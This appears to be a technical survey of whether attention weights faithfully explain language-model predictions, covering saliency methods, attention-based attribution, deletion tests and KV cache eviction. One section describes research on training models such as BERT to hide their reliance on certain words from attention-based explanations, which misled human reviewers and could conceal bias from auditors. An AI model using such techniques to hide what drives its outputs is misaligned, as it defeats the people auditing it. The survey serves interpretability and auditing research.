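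Tutek and Šnajder could also reverse the effect by penalising hidden states during training for straying from their own words' vectors. Shuffling the attention weights then lowered F1 by 43.3 points on IMDb, compared with 13.4 without the penalty, and by 18.0 on SST, compared with 5.0. With the weights unshuffled, the penalty lowered F1 by no more than 1.2 points on any of the five tasks. The models depended more on their attention weights once each hidden state had to represent its own word, although Tutek and Šnajder don't regard the result as foolproof.

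Whether it is reasonable to demand a single explanation also depends on what the explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that Jain and Wallace's demand makes sense if the explanation has to be faithful, but point out that if it only has to be plausible, other explanations don't count against it, and the right test is to ask people whether they find it plausible.

### Models trained to hide what they use

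Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how someone could deliberately make attention weights misleading. They trained classifiers to give almost no attention to certain words that the task required. Unlike most of the work in this dispute, theirs included a transformer, BERT. The table compares an ordinary BERT with one trained to give these words almost no attention. Attention is the share the words receive, averaged over all heads. The second column gives the accuracy when the words are removed from the texts.

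| Task | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary accuracy | Attention on the words | Accuracy when hiding | Attention when hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician (gender words) | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | 0.01% |
| Gender of a biography's subject (pronouns) | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| Sentiment with an irrelevant sentence added (the review itself) | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.9% | under 0.01% |
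| Admission from reference letters (rank and percentile) | 68.2% | 74.7% | 2.6% | 76.2% | under 0.1% |

BERT still depended on the hidden words, because it could not have reached these accuracies without them. Checking each head separately would not have revealed this dependence, because a second version also kept the highest share of attention those words received in any head close to zero. Recurrent models could also hide words, but their accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 76.9% to about 61%.

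The models got round the restriction in different ways, depending on their design. A recurrent model passed information from the pronouns to neighbouring positions before attention was applied, and it still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases when Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining weights on pronouns to zero. A model that didn't mix information between positions gave the pronouns longer vectors, which compensated for their tiny weights. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, should reveal the pronouns' influence in the second model but not in the first. Pruthi and colleagues don't explain how BERT got round the restriction, although they had blocked attention between the hidden words and the rest of the text.

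Three graduate students also saw heatmaps from the surgeon-or-physician task. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention and none when they saw the deceptive weights, although the model relied on gender just as much in both cases. They rated the deceptive heatmaps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. The sample was very small, but the students' answers were nearly unanimous.

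This objection is decisive for auditing, because a company could train a biased model whose attention doesn't reveal the bias. It is much weaker evidence about models that nobody has trained to deceive. Even so, the ordinary BERT gave only 2.6% of its attention to rank and percentile in reference letters, although including them raised accuracy by 6.5 points.

### Saliency methods and the trouble with gradients

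The goal in most papers in the dispute was to show a model's developer which input words mattered most to a prediction. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned why anyone would use attention for this when saliency methods are designed for it. Saliency methods follow the whole path from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one point along it, after the model has already mixed some information between words. Many saliency methods need only one forward and one backward pass through the model. Bastings and Filippova also found it odd to judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients, since one could use the gradients themselves.

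Saliency methods measure different things, however. The gradient measures sensitivity, while the gradient multiplied by the input estimates how much the input contributed. If the output is 3x + y, with x = 0.1 and y = 2, the gradients are 3 and 1 but the contributions are 0.3 and 2, so the ranking reverses. Jain and Wallace used the second measure but ignored its sign. Gradients can also be close to zero when a model is certain, and deleting words can produce texts unlike any in the training data. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge such limits and don't endorse any one method.

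Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out exactly how gradients and attention are related in a transformer with one layer and a linear output. For a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to word t's vector is

gradient = aₜ × ( g + ((vₜ − o) · w) u )

The vector w holds the output layer's weights, vₜ is the word's value, and o is the weighted sum of all the values. The vector g is the direction that raises the output through the word's value, and u is the direction that raises the word's attention score. Both g and u are the same for every word. The attention weight multiplies every term in the gradient, which explains why gradients and attention tend to agree in such simple models.

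With the attention weights held fixed, as in Jain and Wallace's tests, the part with u disappears. Multiplying what is left by the word's vector gives aₜ (vₜ · w), which is exactly what the word contributes to the output. For the four-token example, using the projected values from before and an output layer with weights w = (1, −2), the contributions are:

| Token | Attention weight | Effect of its value, v · w | Contribution |
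|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.911 | −0.04 | −0.036 |
| 2 | 0.017 | −1 | −0.017 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 3 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 1 | 0.045 |

Kendall's tau between the weights and the sizes of the contributions is 0. The gradient is correct in this case, so the disagreement comes entirely from the weights, which contain no information about the values or the output layer.

In deeper models, a low correlation is harder to interpret because the gradient may be wrong too. Lopardo and colleagues report that *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) found little correlation among explanation methods, especially in complex settings. If good methods often disagree with one another, then attention's disagreement with one of them is only weak evidence against it.

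Jain and Wallace partly answered this objection by showing that gradients and leave-one-out effects agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. That would be surprising if gradients were mostly noise. But both measures assign low importance to a word if the text repeats its information elsewhere, so they could agree and still miss the same words. Kendall's tau also counts every pair of words equally, although most words in a long review hardly matter. Jain and Wallace concede that attention might still pick out the few most important ones.

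A low correlation with gradients is therefore weak evidence on its own. The low correlation with leave-one-out effects is stronger evidence, because those effects directly measure how the model's output changes when a word is removed. Serrano and Smith's test avoids the problem because they used gradients only to choose which items to erase, and compared this choice with one based on attention by checking how the erasures affected the model's label.

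### A later defence

Naim and Asher tried to defend attention as an explanation with their correction, efficient attention, which is the same for any two sets of weights that produce the same weighted sum. In principle, adversarial weights that look very different from the original weights could therefore have the same efficient attention. Naim and Asher tested this on Wiegreffe and Pinter's architecture and four of the same datasets, and reported that the original and adversarial weights had similar efficient attention wherever the predictions were close.

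This doesn't answer the main objection, because different sums can lead to the same prediction. A classifier with two labels reduces the sum to a single probability. The correction also removes almost nothing in short texts. An SST sentence has 19 tokens on average, and the hidden states in these models have at least 128 coordinates, so usually only one set of weights gives a particular sum. Efficient attention is then the same as ordinary attention, and an adversary's weights differ from the original weights as much as before. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an SST adversary with a divergence of 0.514 and an F1 of 0.823, less than a point below the original model's F1.

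Naim and Asher also tried to show that changing efficient attention changes the predictions. They replaced each weight a with 1 − a, and the predictions moved by 0.06 to 0.18 on average. But these replacements don't add to 1, so no softmax could produce them. Testing one drastic change also gives little evidence about the many milder ones an adversary could choose.

### How much applies to transformers

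The main experiments by Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter all used recurrent networks or simpler models. So did those of Tutek and Šnajder and of Naim and Asher, who expect their results to extend to modern transformers but didn't test any. Pruthi and colleagues' results for BERT are the strongest evidence from a transformer in this group of papers.

Lopardo and colleagues also trained a classifier with six layers and six heads, and compared its first-layer attention with scores from LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the changes in the output. On one negative film review, the correlation was −0.42, but it rose to 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. Attention picked out many of the influential words but did not show whether they raised or lowered the output. The comparison covers only one review and the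 first layer, whose inputs do not yet mix information from different tokens.

The choice of task may matter as much as the architecture. Bastings and Filippova cite Vashishth and colleagues, who argued that attention matters far less for classifying a single text than for tasks with two texts, such as translation. Translation models get much worse with equal attention weights, while random weights barely affect the performance of text classifiers. Even in translation, high attention on the expected word isn't essential. Pruthi and colleagues trained a recurrent translation model to give only 1.1% of its attention to the English words that matched each German word, down from 20.6%. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 24.4 to 20.6 but stayed above the 18.5 of a model with equal weights.

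### What both sides accept

Jain and Wallace and their critics agree on most of the facts. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention in recurrent classifiers correlates only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different attention weights can accompany the same predictions. They advise against treating attention as the one true, faithful account of how a model links its input to its output. Jain and Wallace accept that gradients are not the ground truth about a model, that a prediction can have several good explanations, and that a model might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights on its own.

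Neither side thinks the weights are arbitrary. Jain and Wallace found a positive correlation in every task, and Serrano and Smith describe attention as a noisy predictor of importance. Bastings and Filippova would stop using attention to measure word importance, but they still consider what attention heads do worth studying.

They still disagree about how good an explanation has to be. Jain and Wallace admit that how strongly attention should correlate with other measures is subjective. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the answer depends on the user's purpose, and recommend testing each model before relying on its attention weights.

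## Tests on language models: changing attention and deleting tokens

Most of the classifiers in the dispute had one attention layer and could often reach the right label without it. A language model has hundreds of attention heads and often has to pick out one word from a long text. Researchers have tested how far such models depend on attention by changing the attention weights and observing the output, and by deleting tokens and checking whether the weights predicted how much worse the output became.

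### Adding attention to function words

One hypothesis is that function words (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) work as relays. A comma's hidden state, for example, would collect information about the clause before it, and later positions would read it from there. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, reasoned that if this is right, more attention to function words should help a model use earlier text. They added a fixed number δ to the attention score of every function word, in every head and layer. The largest δ was 2, which multiplies the exponential of a token's score by e², or about 7.4. In the four-token example, a bias of 2 on token 4 would raise its weight from 0.045 to 0.260 and lower the sink's from 0.911 to 0.706.

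| Model | Random seeds | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant benefit |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant benefit |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse with every δ, by up to 5.0 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 worse at long ones |

In OPT-1.3B, the gains and losses roughly cancelled. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through what their hidden states contain rather than through the attention they receive.

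That conclusion goes too far, because attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. A comma's hidden state can affect a later word only if some head attends to the comma. The experiment can show only that *extra* attention doesn't help, which is roughly what one would expect of a trained model. Training has already adjusted the weights to reduce prediction error, and near a minimum of that error, a small change in either direction makes almost no difference, even if the model depends heavily on what was changed. Dangal and Shakya tried only positive biases. A negative bias or, in the extreme case, blocking attention to function words altogether would be more informative.

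In another experiment, they removed the words themselves, replacing all the prepositions in a stretch of text with line breaks. This lowered OPT-1.3B's probability for a later word by 0.088 on average. At 16 of 21 distances, it lowered the probability more than replacing the same number of content words did. OPT therefore seems to depend on prepositions, even though it gains nothing overall from attending to them more. Llama-3.2-1B did not depend more on prepositions than on content words at any distance.

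It is also unclear how much attention the bias moved. Dangal and Shakya report that δ = 2 raised the mean weight on function words by 16% in OPT and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B, and they checked this only for tokens five positions back. Both increases are surprisingly small. If function words hold a share F of a head's attention, the bias multiplies that share by

e^δ / (1 + F(e^δ − 1))

With δ = 2, an increase of only 24% would require F to be about 0.78 already. That is implausible for a Llama model, where the opening marker usually takes most of the attention. The check may have covered every token five positions back, including content words. OPT's starting value, 0.0113, is identical to the average weight that the paper gives elsewhere for all tokens at that distance. If the check did include content words, the real shift towards function words was larger than reported, and the lack of any benefit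 is somewhat more telling.

The possible harm to Llama-3.2-3B is probably noise. The evidence comes from two random seeds, and the largest loss came with the weakest bias, δ = 0.1, which multiplies an exponential by only 1.1. A real effect should grow with the bias. The paper also reports the results in percentage points of "degradation" without defining the word for this experiment, and it uses the word both for the decline of attention with distance and for damage to predictions. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge several other limits, including that no model had more than 3.2 billion parameters and that they used the same bias in all heads. This could easily help some heads and disrupt others.

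Their last experiment compared attention with the ability to retrieve a fact. The models read four sentences with invented names, separated by filler text, and had to rank the right name above the other three, which happens about 25% of the time by chance. The table shows how often they succeeded, alongside how much less attention an average token gets at 80 positions back than at five.

| Model | Fall in average attention | Right name ranked first at 80 tokens |
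|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

In Dangal and Shakya's figures, the model whose attention falls least retrieves best, and all three models rank in the order that attention predicts. Dangal and Shakya nevertheless say that the difference between Llama and OPT is the opposite of what attention would predict. Three models are too few to show much either way, particularly as GPT-2 is a tenth of the size of the others. Within OPT, however, the success rate rises from 36% at a distance of 10 tokens to 84% at 80, while average attention falls. But the longer distances also put more filler between the competing facts, which may make them easier to distinguish.

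### Learning which heads to trust

Both the bias and the retrieval comparison treat all heads alike, but Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) distinguished between them in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. In earlier work on tracing answers back to a document, averaged attention had been accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others. Heads also differ in what they do; for example, Wu and colleagues had identified "retrieval heads", which copy information directly from the context.

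As an example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini a report of an American football game and asked about a kicker's shortest field goal. The model answered that he made three, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. The fourth head of layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. When the researchers averaged all the heads, a seemingly arbitrary token got the highest score.

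Their method, AT2, gives each head h a coefficient θₕ. The score of a source s, which can be a token or a sentence, is

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ × Aₕ(s)

Here Aₕ(s) is the total weight that head h gives to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete each source with probability 1/2 and measure how likely the model still is to produce its original answer. They do this 32 times for each of 2,000 texts, then choose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the answer. AT2 "deletes" a source by blocking all attention to its tokens in every head and layer. This is the most complete form of attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions.

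Suppose a model has two heads and reads three sentences:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of head A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Attention of head B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Average of the two | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Fall in log-odds when deleted | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The average ranks sentence 1 first, although deleting it has the smallest effect. Coefficients of 0 for head A and 3 for head B reproduce all three effects exactly. In practice, a head's coefficient can also be negative, in which case attention from that head lowers a source's score. The coefficients are the same for every text, so AT2 works only if a head's attention means much the same thing in one text as in the next. AT2 also ignores the values that the attention weights multiply, although a coefficient can account for the usual size of a head's output.

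Deleting half the sources at a time also detects redundant evidence, which leave-one-out misses. If two sentences state the same fact, the answer depends on each one only when the other is deleted. That happens half the time, so each gets half the credit.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summaries and questions about documents. They measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell when they deleted the five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions. On both measures, AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each text, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Fitting a linear model takes at least 32 extra runs of the language model for each text. Coefficients learned from a general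 set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

Learning the coefficients takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of one run, so the method becomes faster overall than making 32 deletions per text after about 2,000 texts. On HotpotQA, where a question needs two passages and most of the others are distractors, answers improved when the model was given only the passages that AT2 ranked highest. They improved less when the passages were ranked by averaged attention.

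AT2 is good evidence that attention weights carry usable information about which tokens a language model depends on. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed deletions to find out which heads carried it, because a person looking at the attention maps of a thousand heads would not know which were informative. They also evaluated AT2 using the same kind of deletion whose effects they had trained it to predict.

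### A flaw in some deletion tests

The usual deletion tests remove a fixed number or percentage of the highest-ranked tokens. Zhao and Shan proposed a softer kind in 2024 that treats each token's score as a probability. The sufficiency test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, blanks out the rest, and measures how close the model's output stays to the original. The comprehensiveness test removes tokens with those same probabilities and measures how far the output moves. Zhao and Shan designed these tests to use the whole range of scores and to avoid the unnatural texts that the usual tests produce.

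Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this design. The expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores, so a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text and looks more sufficient. In the comprehensiveness test it removes more, and looks better there too. Their results for film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B show how bad this can be:

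| Method | Tokens kept on average | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (their own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Last layer's attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every method but one because they kept the most text. Value Zeroing, which directly measures the effect of blanking out each token, came last because it kept the least text.

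Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens. Every method then keeps the same number of tokens on average. Suppose one method scores four tokens 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, the squares of those scores. The two methods rank the tokens identically, but the original test keeps 1.6 tokens on average for the first and 0.88 for the second. With a target of π = 0.4, α is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, and their scores become the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

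After the correction, random scores fall to last place for sufficiency on film reviews with both of the smaller models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The last layer's attention rises to first place with one and second with the other. Averaged over five datasets, it ranks lower for sufficiency, at sixth and fourth of nine methods, and it ranks seventh and fourth for comprehensiveness.

Attention ranks seventh, just below random scores, because of a single dataset, BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. With that model, the comprehensiveness scores on BoolQ are roughly two to three times as large as the highest on any other dataset, so they dominate the average. Without BoolQ, attention would rank second of nine.

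Huang and Chan also ran an ordinary test that deletes tokens in order of rank, 5% at a time, and counts how often the model's answer flips. This test doesn't have the flaw, because it deletes the same number of tokens for every method. The last layer's attention came first of nine on Mistral and third on Llama, again doing well on film reviews and poorly on BoolQ. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also deleted a fixed number of sources, so the flaw doesn't affect their results. It also doesn't affect the tests by Jantsch and colleagues, or those that Cunningham and Cirone used for contribution weights.

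In a variant of the corrected test, Huang and Chan froze the attention weights at their values for the original text, so that blanking out a token changed only the information it supplied. Several gradient methods then consistently beat attention on sufficiency, as one would expect if some heavily weighted tokens contribute little.

Most methods did better than random scores only when the corrected test kept more than half of the text. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the top tokens wrongly. Either way, a large part of each curve covers a range in which no method works well, so small differences in the total area mean little.

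### Larger models

The case for attention was stronger in the largest model that Huang and Chan tested, Llama-3.1-70B. The last layer's attention ranked first of eight methods for sufficiency, with an average of 0.619 against 0.603 for the runner-up, and second for comprehensiveness, with 0.416 against 0.420 for Grad-ELLM. Grad-ELLM's narrow lead may be due to tuning, because in the main experiments Huang and Chan chose how many layers it used based on its results on the same measures. The ranking still needs repeating, since it comes from one model, compressed to four bits per parameter, and Huang and Chan give no margins of error.

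Jantsch and colleagues ran their deletion tests on several models besides Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters. The table uses the same score as before, in percentage points of probability (higher is better). LTP is their own method.

| Task and model | Random | Rollout | Last layer | All heads averaged | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall, Llama-2-7B | 7.5 | 0.7 | 22.3 | 19.1 | 28.8 |
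| Factual recall, Qwen3-4B | 8.1 | −3.5 | 14.8 | 12.9 | 15.8 |
| Factual recall, Mistral-7B | 6.7 | 0.7 | 22.6 | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Factual recall, Qwen2.5-32B | 9.8 | −8.3 | 21.6 | 21.0 | 31.0 |
| Passage questions, Llama-2-7B | 1.3 | 4.7 | 23.1 | 27.9 | 32.4 |
| Passage questions, Qwen3-4B | 1.1 | 22.3 | 46.4 | 79.9 | 81.9 |
| Passage questions, Mistral-7B | 0.1 | 28.9 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 62.9 |
| Film reviews, Llama-2-7B | −1.2 | −27.8 | 1.1 | 31.9 | 26.3 |

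The task mattered more than the model's size. On factual recall, attention was about as far behind LTP in the 32-billion-parameter model as in the two 7-billion-parameter ones. As in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged attention came closest to LTP when the answer was a word or two that the model could copy from a passage it had just read. Having nothing to copy may be why attention did poorly on BoolQ, where the model reads a passage but must answer "true" or "false".

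On the film reviews, attention's performance in one model was a poor guide to its performance in another. Averaged attention beat LTP in Llama-2-7B but was far behind it in Llama-3.1-8B. The last layer's attention was hardly better than chance in Llama-2-7B, although Huang and Chan found it among the best methods for two other models on the same task.

### Answers that depend on earlier reasoning

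Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the answer may depend on the prompt mainly through sentences the model wrote itself. Deleting one sentence of the reasoning and keeping the rest measures only that sentence's direct effect. If a later sentence repeats the result, the deletion may change nothing, even though the model could not have written the later sentence without the earlier one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests of AT2 on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B have the same limit, because the model did not rewrite the later sentences after a deletion.

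Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the indirect effects as well. They first estimate how much each generated sentence owes to every sentence before it, set any negative estimates to zero, and rescale the rest to add up to 1. They then multiply the shares along each path back to the prompt and add up the paths. Suppose an answer owes 0.1 to prompt sentence P, 0.3 to prompt sentence Q and 0.6 to a reasoning step, and the step owes 0.8 to P and 0.2 to Q. Then

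P: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58

Q: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42

Counting only direct influence would have put Q first.

Attention rollout uses the same arithmetic across layers, with poor results. Walker and Ewetz apply this arithmetic across sentences, and their method can start from any measure of influence, including measured effects of deletion. The five measures they tried included integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one, and the same gradients multiplied by attention summed over all heads and layers. They then deleted prompt sentences, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded how much probability the original output kept. The table gives the results for school mathematics problems, where lower is better.

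| Model | Influence counted | Gradients | Gradients × attention | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Direct only | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.285 |
| Llama 3 8B | All paths | 0.412 | 0.409 | 0.221 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Direct only | 0.204 | 0.223 | 0.195 |
| Qwen 3 8B | All paths | 0.196 | 0.218 | 0.154 |

Following all the paths improved every measure. Multiplying by summed attention made almost no difference in Llama and worsened the results in Qwen. The test deletes sentences, which favors the deletion-based measure but not gradients. Attention added nothing useful to gradients on these problems.

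### How few heads matter

Another experiment by Jantsch and colleagues suggests why attention averaged over heads is so unreliable. They used sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to", which the model should continue with "Anna". Using activation patching, they overwrote the outputs of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and measured how much the model's answer changed. About 900 heads had a negligible effect, so nearly 90% of an average over all heads comes from heads that hardly influence this answer. In the same kind of task, earlier researchers had found heads that lower the probability of the right name, and an average counts their attention as if it supported that name.

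Selecting or weighting heads addresses both problems, and it is the main difference between the tests where attention failed and those where it did well. Dangal and Shakya's null result comes from changing all heads in the same way, so it doesn't contradict AT2's success with a separate coefficient for each head. Selecting or weighting heads matters less on tasks where a model copies its answer from a passage, because a plain average is often nearly as good there as a much more elaborate method.

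Even a well-chosen head shows only where its own information came from, and researchers have to choose heads again for each model. The coefficients that Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned from general instructions also worked for summaries and questions, but all of these tasks involve a text supplied in the prompt. The same heads might not identify what matters when a model recalls a fact from training or works through a proof, and checking that would require deleting tokens in those tasks too.

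## Whether present attention predicts which tokens will be needed later

Systems that evict tokens from the KV cache test attention as a measure of importance on a much larger scale than any study of explanations. When such a system deletes a token because it received little attention, the model has to continue without it, and benchmarks measure the resulting loss in performance. Eviction is also a harder test than the deletions described so far, which measured which tokens an existing answer depended on. An eviction method has to select tokens before the model generates its answer, and sometimes before the model processes the question.

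### How H2O, TOVA and SnapKV score tokens

H2O adds up all the attention that a token has received. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026), in *DepthKV*, write this score as

sⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

where i runs over every position after j. H2O keeps the tokens with the highest totals, along with the most recent ones. The total favours early tokens, which more queries can see.

TOVA uses only the latest query and deletes the token that gets the smallest weight from it.

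SnapKV deletes cached tokens once, after the model has read the whole prompt. It averages the attention weight that each earlier token gets from the queries at the last few dozen positions. It then blends each average with those of neighbouring tokens, so it keeps short passages instead of isolated words. *Beyond Mean Attention* (2026) points out that SnapKV ranks every token independently, so it can keep several copies of the same information.

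These rules can disagree completely. Suppose three later positions have the queries (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), in that order, and we count only their attention to the tokens of the four-token example. The last three columns give each method's score, with a window of two queries and without SnapKV's blending.

| Token | Query (−1, 0) | Query (1, 0) | Query (0, 1) | H2O | SnapKV | TOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
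| 1 | 0.009 | 0.911 | 0.102 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.017 | 0.167 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.304 | 0.027 | 0.276 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.185 | 0.045 | 0.455 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

With room for three tokens, H2O deletes token 3, SnapKV deletes token 2 and TOVA deletes token 1. If the next query is (−1, 0) again, SnapKV has deleted token 2, which would have received half the attention. If it is (1, 0), TOVA has deleted token 1, which would have received 91%. Sinks in real models score well against almost every query, so all three methods usually keep them.

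### How much a model can lose

Geh, Chen and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction*, say that eviction is meant to raise throughput with a negligible loss of quality, and that many methods achieve this in practice. Kolawole and Smith (2026) give a recent example in *EPIKV*. A Llama-8B model trained to reason step by step solved 69.9% of the problems in MATH-500 with nothing deleted, and 71.9% when H2O limited the cache to 2,048 tokens. The difference is ten problems out of 495 and may be chance. When the limit was 512 tokens, accuracy fell to 56.6%.

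The cost also depends on the task. Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, deleted part of each text once, after the model had read it. On LongBench, deleting half the tokens with SnapKV lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score only from 45.4 to 43.7. The losses were much larger for Qwen3-8B on RULER texts of 16,000 tokens, where its full-cache score was 93.0:

| Method | 10% deleted | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
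|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 88.7 | 80.5 | 61.6 | 39.8 | 27.5 |
| TOVA | 88.3 | 81.7 | 76.3 | 68.7 | 52.4 |
| KeyDiff | 89.0 | 83.3 | 74.4 | 66.9 | 53.4 |
| Expected Attention | 93.2 | 91.0 | 83.9 | 67.7 | 56.5 |

SnapKV loses more than half of the full score when it deletes three quarters of the tokens. TOVA relies on attention weights just as much and still scores 68.7, so SnapKV's drop must come partly from how it uses the weights.

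SnapKV's losses also vary between studies. In *A Simple Plug-in for Improving Eviction-Based KV Cache Compression* (2026), its LongBench average fell from 50.1 to 49.1 as the share of the cache deleted rose from 25% to 75%. In Kim and Park's tests with Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 45.0 to 40.8 over the same range. Such differences may depend on whether the prompt already contains the question when SnapKV deletes cache entries. If it does, the queries in the window probably match the passage with the answer. If the question arrives later, the window covers only the last lines of the document. *RestoreKV* (2026) tested methods that delete entries before the question is known, and found that losses were modest when little was deleted but grew as the cache shrank.

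The effect of H2O's rule also depends on the layer. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer applied it to one layer at a time and measured the quality of the model's summaries. Quality dropped sharply for a few layers and hardly changed, or even improved, for some others, so low total attention is a more reliable sign that a token can be dropped in some layers than in others. The sensitive layers differed between models and between datasets.

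A long text may contain thousands of tokens that the task never requires, so a good score after deletion doesn't prove that attention found the right ones. The method has to be compared with a rule that ignores attention. *TwinKV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), an early version of their paper on rare keys, compares SnapKV, which selects tokens by attention, with StreamingLLM, which keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones. With half the tokens deleted, Qwen3-4B scored 32.6 on LongBench with SnapKV and 24.9 with StreamingLLM, compared with 36.8 for the full cache. On RULER texts of 4,000 tokens, StreamingLLM did better (63.0 against 57.5), although SnapKV was ahead again at 16,000. Attention therefore finds useful tokens in the middle of ordinary documents, but on some synthetic tasks it is no better than position.

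Deleting tokens at random is an even simpler baseline. *Random Attention* (2026) proposes doing this for models that write long chains of reasoning, in which much of the text is redundant. The method fails when a fact appears only once and the model needs it much later. It never recovered a passcode stated 57 rounds of deletion before the question, whereas R-KV, which combines attention with a penalty for similar keys, recovered it 84% of the time. So a good scoring rule can protect a fact for a long time, but this result doesn't show whether R-KV's attention or its penalty was responsible.

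### Queries that haven't arrived yet

An eviction method that uses observed attention knows only which tokens earlier queries matched. *When to Evict, Not What to Keep* (2026) makes the problem precise by comparing the logarithm of the softmax denominator before and after deletion. If the deleted tokens held a share ρ of a query's attention, the logarithm falls by

−log(1 − ρ)

In the example, deleting token 2 causes errors of 0.02 and 0.18 for the two queries in SnapKV's window, but an error of 0.70 if the next query is (−1, 0). SnapKV keeps the error small for queries the model has already processed, but the actual error builds up over later queries.

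Other recent work describes the same weakness. *DefensiveKV* calls the assumption that a fixed set of entries stays important "inherently fragile", and *ResKV* (2026) adds that tokens with low scores can together hold a lot of attention and become useful again later. *Cache You Later* describes a system that moves evicted entries to slower memory and restores some of them between the turns of a conversation. This improved retrieval, so some of the evicted entries held information that later turns needed.

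In the ValueDiff paper, Park and colleagues measured how much the most attended tokens change from query to query. They ran nine models on eight texts of 2,048 tokens and picked 128 positions in each text. For every pair of positions, they took the 256 tokens with the largest attention weights at each one, counting only tokens visible to both, and calculated the Jaccard index, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. The average index was between 0.33 and 0.40 for seven of the models. An index of 0.35 means that the sets share about 133 of their 256 tokens.

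Some of that overlap is expected by chance. At early positions, the two queries can see not many more than 256 tokens, so the sets have to overlap. Random sets chosen in the same way would have an average index of about 0.25. Late in the text, the index for Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B fell to between 0.25 and 0.27, compared with about 0.18 for random sets.

However, the comparison is a strict test of attention as a predictor. When a few tokens hold most of a head's weight, the tokens ranked 50th to 256th may have tiny, almost equal weights, so their order hardly matters. Attention from single queries also varies more than the averages that H2O and SnapKV use. The highest index, 0.48 for GPT-OSS-20B, may be an artefact. Half of that model's layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens, so the top 256 tokens in those layers must include some with no weight, and the software may break these ties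 the same way every time.

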